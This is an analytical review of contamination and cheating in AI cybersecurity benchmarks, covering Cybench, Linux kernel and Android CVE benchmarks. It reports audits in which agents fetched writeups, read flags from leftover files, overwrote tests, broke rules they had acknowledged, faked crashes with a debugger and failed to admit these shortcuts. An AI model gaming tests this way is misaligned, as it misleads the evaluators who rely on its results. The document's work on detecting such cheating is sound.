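| Guards against exposure | Test software hides the flag from the model | Unreleased challenges and a separate container for each agent | Live event with a 72-hour limit |

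## Cybench: solutions remembered, looked up or left in the files

Live competitions give evaluators unpublished challenges, but only for a few days. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was designed to offer a similar benefit with a fixed set of 40 recent challenges, taken from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The best agent in the paper solved 17.5% of them. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting a perfect score on most of the set. By then, newer models had knowledge cutoffs later than every task, and auditors had caught agents fetching solutions from the web. Estimates of how often this happens range from 0.3% of all runs to 37.1% of successful runs.

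### Challenges chosen with their solutions

Seventeen of the tasks come from Hack The Box's 2024 Cyber Apocalypse competition, 12 from SekaiCTF in 2022 and 2023, nine from GlacierCTF in 2023 and two from HKCert, a government competition in Hong Kong. Sixteen are in cryptography, eight in web attacks and six in reverse engineering. The other ten cover forensics, exploiting compiled programs and miscellaneous skills. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

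The team favored competitions with detailed and complete writeups. Published solutions help testers confirm that an old challenge still works, but favoring them also meant that good answers to most of the tasks were online before the benchmark existed. The team then wrote a script for each task that solves it and prints the flag, and published the scripts with the benchmark.

Cybench also published intermediate questions and answers, which give partial credit to agents that can't finish a task. In an HKCert task called MOTP, a website requires a password and a one-time code. Its source files reveal the login details, and a programming error lets a visitor bypass the code. The intermediate questions cover which file contains the error and what kind of input exploits it. A model trained on the answers would have learned most of the attack even if its training data included no contestant's writeup.

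### How quickly the cutoffs caught up

The table shows how many tasks were released after the month of each model's stated knowledge cutoff. It covers seven of the eight models tested in 2024 and omits Mixtral 8x22B, which has no published cutoff.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Tasks released later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 26 of 40 |
| GPT-4o and o1-preview | October 2023 | 26 of 40 |
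| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 17 of 40 |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B | December 2023 | 17 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0 of 40 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that training contamination probably had little or no effect on the results, except perhaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the successful runs were on tasks newer than the model's cutoff. The one exception they name is GPT-4o's run on MOTP, which succeeded only with the help of the intermediate questions.

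Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, solving seven tasks to GPT-4o's five. A difference of two tasks is too small to attribute to exposure, and the results by difficulty suggest that exposure helped little. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Every task was older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cutoff, so if it had remembered the writeups well, it should have solved some of the harder tasks too.

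The newest tasks date from March 2024, so the training data of any model with a later cutoff, such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, could include solutions to all of them. Zhang and colleagues planned to add tasks over time and received contributions from other competitions, but the best-known scores still come from the original 40. Those 40 can't be used to compare a newer model's performance on tasks from before and after its cutoff, because they all predate it.

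### Scores in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports Cybench results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The score is the average success rate per attempt, known as pass@1. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says it ran 39 of the 40 tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In February 2026, the Claude Opus 4.6 card still used Cybench for general coverage, alongside harder challenges that Anthropic had developed with partners. The Claude Mythos Preview card followed two months later. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of that card's cyber chapter, Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks and reported scores of 100% for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% for Opus 4.5.

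Opus 4.5's score therefore rose seven points between the two cards, from 82% of 39 tasks (about 32 solved) to 89% of 35 (about 31 solved). If the runs were otherwise the same, Opus 4.5 had mostly failed the four tasks that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic said it used the smaller set because of limited infrastructure, but dropping those tasks would also have moved scores closer to 100%.

Anthropic considers Cybench saturated and no longer informative enough about frontier models. That is fair however the models got their scores, because a test can't rank two models that both pass it completely. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, object that Anthropic calculated the near-perfect Opus 4.6 score without checking transcripts for shortcuts. They reviewed system cards and technical reports from seven developers and found that none of the four that evaluated hacking ability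 reported this kind of audit for those tests. In its later system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded suspicious runs from its software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its cyber tests.

### What auditors found in the logs

Zhang and colleagues found the first environment leaks while building the benchmark. In one case, an agent entered the task server directly because it shared an environment with the server. In another, an agent recovered a flag from data left over from the set-up. The team isolated the server and cleared the leftover data. The agents also had internet access, but the team saw no case of an agent getting an answer that way.

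In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old Cybench logs and had people check the successful shortcuts. Three solves by GPT-5 and one by o3 relied on online solutions. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the flag format and submitted the match. In CAISI's overview of the findings, Hamin and Edelman reported that such solves made up 0.3% of all Cybench logs and treated this as a lower bound. Four solves at that rate imply roughly 1,300 runs.

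CAISI also saw agents find an answer that had been left in a configuration file by mistake. Flag guessing was much more common but never worked. All 14 models in that part of the review tried it on at least one task, usually by combining words and clues from the challenge description.

The next audit, the Meerkat study of April 2026, examined 464 successful Cybench runs. In 16 runs (3.4%), spread across four models, the agent had searched for public writeups or had overwritten tests. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the study as the closest precedent to their own.

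In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company that builds and tests AI agents, reported on tests of 22 models from seven developers. Each model attempted 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks once under each of three prompts. The agents had a terminal, Python and dedicated tools for searching and reading the web. Runs were limited to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, whichever came first.

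The baseline prompt had no rule about looking up answers. The standard prompt included instructions to exploit the real vulnerability and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. The severe prompt included a list of forbidden actions, a notice that the run was monitored and a threat of automatic failure.

A language model then reviewed every transcript. It flagged a run if the agent searched for that challenge's solution or looked for the answer in its own environment, but it allowed searches for general techniques. Because the model tended to miss signs of lookup in long transcripts, the team added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the model reconsider cases where the two disagreed and sent unresolved cases to a person. The team did not measure the reviewer's accuracy separately before the study.

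| | Baseline | Standard rule | Severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with a flagged action | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Clean solves | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| All runs with a flagged action | 167 | 90 | 43 |

The standard condition has fewer runs because the team excluded Grok 4.20, which in that condition mostly stopped without attempting the tasks. At baseline, 21 of the 22 models had at least one flagged run. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no tasks.

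The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the same behaviour on its own cyber tasks and found that every model tested tried a prohibited or out-of-scope shortcut at least some of the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gives an attempt rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers these figures lower bounds. After manually reviewing transcripts, it says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include a successful shortcut.

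AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. They didn't reliably admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, so an auditor has to examine an agent's actions as well as its explanations.

### Why the rates differ so much

CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the headline Meerkat and Dreadnode figures are shares of successful runs. As a share of all runs, Dreadnode's baseline rate is 15.4% (78 of 506), which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

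Dreadnode's agents had dedicated search tools, which probably explains part of the remaining difference. In the CAISI runs, GPT-5 and o3 had to find walkthroughs with their general coding tools. Of Dreadnode's 167 flagged baseline runs, 161 involved a web search.

The audits also used different standards for counting a run. CAISI counted solves in which the agent had obtained an online solution. Dreadnode flagged an agent for searching for one, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the challenge itself. Dreadnode's most quoted measure of behaviour, a "cheat propensity" of 33.0%, is higher still because it includes failed attempts, which account for 89 of the 167 flagged runs.

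Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that default instructions may have lowered the rates in earlier audits. This could be true of some runs in the Meerkat study, whose 3.4% rate is close to the 5.9% that Dreadnode found under its severe prompt. But it doesn't explain CAISI's low rate. The agency acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts had not told models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

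The age of the models is a better explanation for CAISI's result. GPT-5 and o3 were among the newest models in its logs, and it found no successful lookups by the other nine, which included GPT-4o and several earlier versions of Claude. CAISI detected no lookups by DeepSeek-R1-0528, and Dreadnode flagged none of its runs even though the model had search tools. This is only one model, but its results suggest that tools alone don't produce the behaviour. Greater capability doesn't seem to be the cause either, because neither Dreadnode nor AISI found a clear relationship between ability and the rate of attempted shortcuts. AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train each model.

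"Cheating" also means different things in these studies. CAISI's *Background* defines it by the evaluator's intent, so an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule. AISI looks for actions that are prohibited or outside the task's scope. Agents in Dreadnode's baseline had search tools and no instruction against using them to find a solution. Looking up a writeup made the result less useful as a measure of hacking ability, but an agent could reasonably have treated it as allowed.

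### Was the score inflated fivefold?

Kouremetis and colleagues report that lookup and similar shortcuts inflated scores by up to five times. The figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks at baseline but solved only two cleanly. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.4 would have failed the other eight without the flagged actions. The other prompts test that assumption.

| Model | Baseline passes | Baseline clean solves | Ratio | Clean solves, standard rule | Clean solves, severe rule |
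|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 2.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 1.3 | 17 | 16 |

When the prompt forbade lookup, GPT-5.4 had nine clean solves under the standard rule and seven under the severe one, so its baseline score of ten was inflated by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. For Opus 4.8, the inflation disappears under the standard rule, with 20 clean solves compared with 19 baseline passes of any kind. The fivefold ratio is also fragile because it rests on only two clean solves, and a third would have reduced it to 3.3.

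Opus 4.8's baseline result shows how the metric can underestimate ability. It had flagged actions on 15 of the 23 tasks, leaving only eight on which it could record a clean solve. It solved all eight. The clean solve rate is the product of two things:

clean solve rate = share of runs with no flagged action × success rate in those runs.

For all the models at baseline, this was 67% × 39%, or 26%. Under the severe rule it was 92% × 38%, or 34%. Clean solves rose from 132 to 174 between the two because fewer runs were disqualified; the success rate in runs without lookup hardly changed. Under the standard rule that rate rose to 44%, so some models may also have tried harder or had an easier mix of tasks left.

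The total number of passes gives a better estimate of how much the shortcuts helped. The 21 models tested both with and without the standard rule passed 205 tasks without it and 204 with it. Passes flagged for a shortcut fell from 75 to 30, while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Clean passes therefore replaced nearly all the flagged passes that were lost, though not necessarily on the same tasks.

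Under the severe rule, the 22 models had 185 passes in total, 25 fewer than at baseline. Some of this drop could be chance. Even when neither of two prompts led to a flagged action, a model's result on a task changed between them 18.9% of the time. For one model's 23 tasks, this gives a margin of about 1.96 × √(23 × 0.189), or four tasks, which matches the paper's estimate. The same rate gives a margin of 19 across all 506 pairs of runs. If the results vary independently, the drop is therefore between 6 and 44 passes (1 to 9 percentage points).

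Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the entire 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and the clean solve rate to cheating. The drop under the severe rule suggests that shortcuts added fewer than 15 points. Even that smaller estimate may be too high, because a threat of automatic failure could also discourage legitimate steps. For example, Opus 4.8 had no flagged passes under either rule, yet it fell from 20 clean solves under the standard rule to 14 under the severe one, a drop larger than the paper's margin for chance.

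Requiring weaker agents to search the web nearly doubled their scores on NYU CTF Bench. Lookup seems to have mattered less on Cybench because the newer models could solve many of the tasks without it, as the formula for inflation predicts when unaided ability is high.

Dreadnode's results also don't show that Anthropic's near-perfect scores came from looking up solutions. Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 96% of attempts in Anthropic's tests but passed only 14 of Dreadnode's 23 tasks at baseline, despite having web search. Differences in the agent, the time limit and the choice of tasks are more plausible reasons for that gap. Anthropic says it gave its models a code editor and a terminal but doesn't mention a search tool. If the terminal had internet access, a model could still have used it to fetch a solution, so only an audit or a blocked connection could rule out lookup.

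### Prompts and network limits

Adding a rule to the prompt is easy, and it had a large effect. Under the severe rule, Opus 4.8 went from flagged actions on 15 tasks to none, and 14 of the 22 models had no flagged passes. The other eight had 11 in total. In one case under the standard prompt and seven under the severe one, an agent acknowledged the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

The severe rule reduced the number of runs with flagged web searches from 161 to 25, but the number in which an agent looked for the answer in its own environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only with the severe prompt. The rise is small, and each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so it is weak evidence that the rule made agents switch from one shortcut to another. Kouremetis (2026), in a summary also called *Every Model Cheats*, says the prompts increased cheating in four models,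 but the full paper says such increases can't be distinguished from chance.

Blocking the internet stops lookups more reliably, but it can also prevent legitimate work. CAISI saw agents use the internet to install software, read documentation and factor large numbers for cryptography challenges. It now lets agents install packages and visit approved sites in its cyber tests. Inspect Evals' ready-to-run version of *Cybench* uses a sandbox with domain filtering by default. Testers who choose unrestricted internet access must first acknowledge the risks.

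CAISI's automatic reviewer became much more reliable when it received the official writeups and solution scripts, because it could compare an agent's method with the intended one. But publishing these files can contaminate future models, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request or making them harder to collect automatically. It is too late to do either for Cybench, because its solutions have been online for years. Evaluators can now keep answers secret only by adding private tasks, as CAISI has done for CVE-Bench.

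### What a clean transcript leaves open

None of these audits measured training contamination. They checked for actions such as searches, downloads and attempts to read protected files, but a model that memorized a solution in training can reproduce it without any of these. Even the newest Cybench tasks had been public for more than two years when Dreadnode published its results.

In 2024, for example, no model found the error in MOTP's login check without guidance. A newer model that goes straight to the error may be better at reading code, or it may have learned the answer from the benchmark's published questions. Dreadnode's method would record a clean solve in either case.

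A rule against searching doesn't stop an agent from using a writeup it remembers, and might even encourage this because the agent can't look the writeup up. Some of the 174 clean solves under each rule could therefore depend on training contamination. The clean solve rate can be too low because it excludes agents that searched for help they didn't need, and too high because it includes solves that used remembered methods. The published results don't show which error is larger.

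The models' failed flag guesses in CAISI's tests are weak evidence that they hadn't memorised the flags themselves. A model that had memorised a flag could have submitted it immediately, but 14 models made many attempts without a correct guess. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they may have guessed mainly on tasks whose flags they didn't know.

The perfect scores also make memory harder to assess. If every task is exposed (*e* = 1), the formula for inflation implies that the score *s* satisfies

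1 − *s* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in 2024, so *m*, the share of tasks it couldn't solve unaided but answered from memory, could not have been more than 0.175, even if it solved nothing unaided (*p* = 0). A score of 100% doesn't limit *m* in this way. The model could have solved every task itself, or it could have solved half and remembered the rest. Strong results in new competitions make the second possibility less likely for the best models, but Cybench can't test it.

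Comparing the newer models with a clean older one wouldn't help much either. A model would need a training cutoff in 2023 to predate the 26 newest tasks, and the best such model in the original tests solved only five of the 40 tasks without guidance. An evaluator could instead ask for the flags without providing the files, or alter the challenges so that remembered methods fail, but the audits did neither.

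### Exposure facts

| Fact | Cybench |
|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Cyber Apocalypse 2024, SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023, GlacierCTF 2023 and HKCert |
| Year published | 2024, using competitions from 2022 to 2024 |
| Full solution public | Yes, in writeups for most tasks and in the benchmark's solution scripts for all of them |
| Answer is a fixed string | Yes, one flag per task |
| Guards against exposure | Tasks newer than most cutoffs in 2024; separate task servers. Some evaluators later added rules against lookup, domain filtering and transcript audits |

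## Exploiting known CVEs before and after the knowledge cutoff

Cybench's tasks are too old for a cutoff comparison on the newest models. CVEs offer a steady supply of newer tasks because people keep reporting vulnerabilities. In a 2026 study of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, two models did better by 3 and 6 percentage points on flaws that developers had fixed before the cutoff. Gaps that small could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out an effect of more than 20 points.

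### What is public by the time of a test

Information about a vulnerability usually comes out in stages. Suppose the developers of PhotoShelf, a fictional photo gallery, add a fix to their public code on 1 June and publish an advisory and a CVE entry a week later. A researcher posts a proof of concept in July, and another publishes a full analysis in September. The following year, a benchmark team builds a task around the flaw.

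| Date | What becomes public | What a model could remember | What it would still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The fix | Which code changed | Work out the flaw and how to reach it |
| 8 June | The advisory and CVE entry | The kind of flaw and the affected versions | Work out how to trigger it |
| July | The proof of concept | Input that triggers the flaw | Turn it into the attack that the test requires |
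| September | The full analysis | The whole method | Adapt the method to the test's server |

The order can vary, for example when attackers discover a flaw before the developers do. "Before the cutoff" is also ambiguous because these events happen on different dates. A model with a cutoff of 15 June could have learned about PhotoShelf's fix and advisory, but not the proof of concept.

Linux flaws can take even longer to pass through these stages. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) reports that a fix in the main version of the kernel often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and that some fixes have taken more than half a year because maintainers overlooked them. Attackers can study the public fix during that time, so the ability to trigger a known flaw is useful to them as well as a test of a model.

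Benchmark tasks often give the agent some of the public material on a CVE. If the prompt already includes the fix, having memorized the fix adds little, and memorization matters mainly if it covers a proof of concept or analysis published later.

### One hundred flaws in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system, so a flaw in it can expose the whole machine. Pu and colleagues took their 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating attacks on Linux. The flaws became public between 2023 and 2025. KernelCTF has also published a writeup and working attack code for many of them, after a grace period following the fix.

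Each test had four steps:

1. The software built the kernel as it was just before the fix.
2. The agent received the fix and the developer's message explaining it. It could read the kernel's source code, run programs in a virtual machine and use a debugger, but it had no internet access.
3. The agent had up to ten hours to write an ordinary program that made the kernel crash.
4. A script checked the logs for a crash.

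A crash shows that the agent triggered a flaw, which is much less than taking control of the machine. Pu and colleagues also inspected the stronger model's successes by hand to confirm that the crashes came from the right flaw. In four cases, an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash, and they counted these as failures.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting triggered 56 of the 100 flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium setting triggered 47. Both models have a stated knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. Developers submitted fixes for 58 of the flaws by that date and for the other 42 after it.

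| Model | Fixed before the cutoff | Fixed after the cutoff | Gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex, medium | 28 of 58 (48.3%) | 19 of 42 (45.2%) | 3.0 points | −17 to 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max, highest | 34 of 58 (58.6%) | 22 of 42 (52.4%) | 6.2 points | −13 to 26 |

The intervals use the standard-error formula for two separate groups. For the stronger model,

SE = √[0.586 × 0.414/58 + 0.524 × 0.476/42] ≈ 0.101,

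which gives a gap of 6.2 points, plus or minus about 20.

That range includes zero, so exposure may have had no effect, but it also includes effects large enough to change how the score should be interpreted. If all 58 older flaws were exposed and the model could trigger 52.4% of them without relying on memory, a 6.2-point gap would mean that it triggered 13% of the rest because of memory. With a 26-point gap, that share would be 55%. Distinguishing a 6.2-point gap from zero would require nearly 500 flaws in each group.

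Pu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for either model, with *p*-values of 0.84 and 0.55, and concluded that success was not sensitive to the cutoff. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The second model's result adds little independent support, because both models tried to exploit the same flaws.

The sample was large enough to detect a larger effect. Some flaws are race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The stronger model triggered 29% of the race conditions and 64% of the other flaws, a gap of 35 ± 21 percentage points.

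Race conditions made up about 24% of the flaws both before and after the cutoff, and the main types of memory error were also evenly spread across the two groups. Differences in difficulty are therefore less of a problem here than in the comparison between NYU CTF Bench and live competitions, although the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured.

Dating each flaw by its fix may hide some of the effect. A flaw fixed in September 2024 counts as old, but KernelCTF would probably have published the writeup after the cutoff. For some of the 58 older flaws, the training data may therefore include the fix but not the writeup, which would shrink the gap between old and new flaws. Grouping flaws by the date of the first public proof of concept would test memory of exploits, which matters more than memory of fixes.

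Pu and colleagues also used the lack of a significant cutoff effect to justify testing their agent on an older set of flaws. They needed older flaws to compare the agent with SyzDirect, a tool that triggers kernel flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs, because SyzDirect doesn't work on newer kernels. The agent triggered 57 of 85 flaws (67%), compared with SyzDirect's published result of 42 out of 100. Exposure is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point lead, but the cutoff comparison can't exclude an effect of that size.

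### Other signs of memory in the kernel study

A model that remembered a proof of concept might succeed on its first try. The two models had 16 first-try successes between them, and ten (62%) were on flaws fixed before the cutoff. Such flaws made up almost the same share of all successes, 60%. This small sample provides no evidence that first-try successes came mainly from memory.

Another experiment removed the developer's message and left only the changed code. The stronger model's total fell from 56 to 39, and the other model's fell from 47 to 36. The models attempted the same flaws with and without the messages, so the paired formula applies and gives drops of 17 ± 10 and 11 ± 10 points. If the models had remembered these messages well, removing them should have made little difference. However, Pu and colleagues also told the agent not to retrieve or infer the messages, which may have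 caused part of the drop.

Pu and colleagues break down the results of this experiment by how much each message revealed, but not by date. Splitting the results by date would have made the experiment a better test of exposure. If a model remembers old messages, removing the messages should lower its score less on flaws from before the knowledge cutoff than on later ones.

The failures offer a little more evidence about whether the agent had memorized published attacks. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that have public writeups but that the agent did not trigger in any version of the experiment. In eight, it got the cause wrong. In one, it focused on the part of the kernel named in the fix, while KernelCTF's published attack targeted a related part. An agent that had memorized the attack should have avoided this mistake, provided the writeup was online before the cutoff.

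Chance also affected individual results. When Pu and colleagues ran the stronger model again on all 100 flaws, it succeeded on 52, down from 56. The outcome changed for 18 flaws, with 11 successes only in the first run and seven only in the second. A success on one old flaw and a failure on one new flaw are therefore almost no evidence of whether the model relied on memory.

### Three new CVEs are too few

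*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder benchmark, KEX-bench, with 45 tasks built on 20 Linux and 20 Windows CVEs. In each task, an agent must turn a flaw into a specific building block of an attack, such as reading protected memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen memory address.

A checking program picks new targets or secret values for each run, so an old attack with stored values fails, just as a remembered flag fails after testers change it. Jang and colleagues ran six tests with outdated values, and the checker rejected all six. A model can still reuse a remembered method with the new values.

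Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent software and model. They compared each CVE's publication date with the models' documented cutoffs, but decided not to calculate separate success rates for CVEs published before and after the cutoffs. Three of the 40 CVEs are newer than at least one cutoff. All three are newer than the cutoffs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, but only one is newer than the cutoff for each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5 has no documented cutoff.

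Counting every combination separately would produce 16 results on new CVEs without a proof of concept and another 16 with one, but these results cover only three flaws, so the effective sample is smaller. Thirteen of the 16 results are also on Windows, where agents without a proof of concept succeeded in only 3 of 220 attempts. A low score on the new CVEs could therefore reflect the harder platform.

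The choice of models would distort the comparison too. Nine of the 16 results come from Haiku 4.5, which Jang and colleagues tested with two agents, and Gemma 4 31B. Without a proof of concept, neither model solved any of the 45 tasks, old or new. Pooling the results would therefore make success appear to drop sharply after the cutoff even if exposure had no effect.

### An older model as a control

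An evaluator can help show whether a flaw is exploitable without prior exposure by testing an older model whose cutoff predates the flaw's disclosure. If the older model succeeds, a newer model's success on the same flaw is less suspicious, because the task evidently doesn't require having read about it. If the older model fails, the evaluator learns little, since that model may just be less capable.

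Estimating the size of an exposure effect requires the difference-in-differences design and many flaws published between the knowledge cutoffs of the two models being compared. KEX-bench has only two such flaws for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and Haiku is too weak to act as a control.

The other kernel study covers more flaws, but both of its models share a cutoff, so it has no older model to serve as a control. A model trained before 2023 would predate all the flaws, but it would probably trigger very few of them. Even a capable control would add uncertainty. If its gap were as uncertain as that of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and independent of it, the margin of error would grow from about 20 points for one gap to 28 for the difference between the two.

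### What a proof of concept is worth

KEX-bench gives better evidence of how much a published solution helps. Agents attempted every task twice, both times with a description of the flaw and the fix, and once with a proof of concept as well.

| Agent and model | Solved without a proof of concept | Solved with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
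| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 16 of 45 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Six other combinations | 1 of 270 | 12 of 270 |
| All | 37 of 495 (7.5%) | 113 of 495 (22.8%) |

The proof of concept turned about 17% of failures into successes overall, and 53% for Opus 4.6. The strongest models benefited most. Similarly, when CTF-Dojo gave models writeups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most in percentage points. Weak models often couldn't use the help, so a test on weak models may underestimate how much exposure helps strong ones.

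Chance can't easily explain the overall pattern, although single scores are unreliable. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 25 Linux tasks with a proof of concept and five without one. When Jang and colleagues repeated the proof-of-concept version five times, GPT-5.4 solved between 8 and 13 tasks.

These gains are a rough guide to how much remembering a proof of concept could help a model. Remembering one would usually help less than being given one, because a model rarely recalls a whole program exactly. But some models may already have remembered proofs of concept in the version that didn't supply them, so a model that had never seen one might gain more from receiving it than these models did. A model that remembered a complete attack could also gain more, since it would know the later steps.

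Even with a proof of concept, 382 of the 495 attempts failed. Triggering a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. Without help, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed fault in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but completed only 14. The study by Pu and colleagues required only triggering the flaw, so a remembered proof of concept would have been nearly the complete answer.

The same consideration applies to other CVE benchmarks. Jang and colleagues describe CVE-Bench as testing attacks on web applications, and ExploitGym as testing complete attacks on ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. Remembering how to trigger a flaw should help less in ExploitGym than in a test that stops at a crash, though remembering a full published attack could help in either.

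### Known flaws in realistic web systems

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into stages and tests nine models on each. It has 346 tasks in 12 simulated systems. A model may have to gather possible weaknesses, rule out those that don't apply, choose what to attack next, write the attack, or repair one that doesn't run.

Across the 12 systems, the team counted 208 weaknesses with a CVE number and 83 without one. Some CVEs may appear twice because two of the systems run different versions of the same application. The 83 include weak passwords and poor configuration, and people often discuss such weaknesses in blogs and forums. One system, however, contains a zero-day, a flaw with no public documentation.

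When gathering weaknesses, the models found an average of 45% of those that the human experts had listed, but only 17% of those without a CVE number. This difference is at least partly due to how searchable the information is, because in this stage the models wrote search plans and a web search service carried them out. CVE databases use a standard format that makes entries easy to find, while a forum post may describe the same kind of problem in unfamiliar terms. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that the models remember CVEs.

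All nine models missed the zero-day. That is the expected result if they depended on published information, but one flaw isn't enough to tell whether they missed it because it was new or because it was difficult.

Yang and colleagues also compared tasks involving CVEs from before and after the models' cutoffs. They report no consistent advantage for the older CVEs across the stages and conclude that exposure had only a limited effect. But most of the models were weak at these tasks, and KEX-bench suggests that weak models gain little even from a proof of concept in the prompt.

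The team gives two other reasons to expect little contamination: it customised the systems and did not publish the expert answers before the tests. Models are therefore unlikely to have trained on the tasks themselves. But the team based the systems on public incident reports and news coverage, and extended existing projects such as Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable software. Models may have trained on those sources, so derivative contamination is still possible.

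The other reason is more convincing. When a task depended on details of a vulnerability, the prompt supplied them, so the model had less to gain from remembering them. Even so, on average only 26% of the attacks that models wrote had the intended effect. In nearly half of the failed examples, the model had left out required settings. For instance, GPT-4o included four of the twelve settings that one attack needed.

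A further experiment shows how much it helps to know the right steps. Yang and colleagues built a simple system in which GPT-4o worked through the stages in order, then replaced some of its intermediate answers with the experts' answers:

| Expert answers supplied | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| List of weaknesses | 50% |
| List, with weaknesses that don't apply removed | 53% |
| Both of the above, and which weaknesses to attack first | 67% |

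In the experiment, knowing which flaws matter and in what order to use them more than doubled the success rate. A model that remembered an incident report might have much of the same information, so it could benefit without recalling any attack code. The experiment doesn't show how often models remember such reports.

### Rediscovering an old flaw and finding a new one

When the prompt names a CVE, the agent must exploit a known flaw. If the agent can choose what to attack, evaluators also need to know whether the flaw it found is new. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) addressed this problem with 13 open-source Android applications.

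The team wrote 495 checks, called probes, for things an attacker should not be able to do. For example, in Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, another app should not be able to change the phone's recorded location. If the location changes after the agent's attack, the agent gets credit, even if nobody knew about the flaw when the team wrote the probe. One agent found such a flaw, which now has a CVE number.

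Zhang and colleagues contrast this approach with CVE-Bench, which checks for the known result of attacking each CVE, and with CyberGym, which looks for general signs of failure such as a crash. They argue that a test based on a fixed list of known vulnerabilities can measure only how well agents rediscover them.

A triggered probe doesn't show which flaw the agent used or whether that flaw was already public. To find out, the team replays the attack against two versions of the application, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw fixed. If the attack works only on the unfixed version, the team attributes it to that flaw. Evaluators can then compare the date the flaw became public with the model's knowledge cutoff.

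Of the team's 24 reference flaws, 23 came to light during the project and one was a public CVE that predated it. Across all settings, five agents exploited 19 of them. An agent that exploits the older CVE has still attacked the application successfully, and a real attacker would benefit just as much. But the agent may have remembered the flaw and hasn't discovered a new one, so the result should count as a successful attack but not as a discovery.

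A model is very unlikely to have trained on a published solution for the other 23 flaws. The agents still tended to find the same flaws. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and all five agents found the same four. In 42 of the 44 cases where an agent succeeded on both attempts at a task and the team could identify the flaws, both attempts involved the same ones. At most one of the 19 flaws was public beforehand, so models can agree closely without having memorised the answers. On an old benchmark, such agreement might look like evidence of shared training data.

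A model can already know the code around a new flaw. The same agents succeeded in 41 of 125 cases when given the application's source code and in 36 of 125 when given only a scrambled copy of the finished app. The small difference may mean that they were good at analysing the finished app, but they could also have remembered some of the source code, since all 13 projects are open source.

Zhang and colleagues therefore don't treat the version without source code as free of memorisation. It wasn't fully isolated from the web either, because the models' built-in search tools bypassed the team's network restrictions. The researchers checked the transcripts for lookups as a result.

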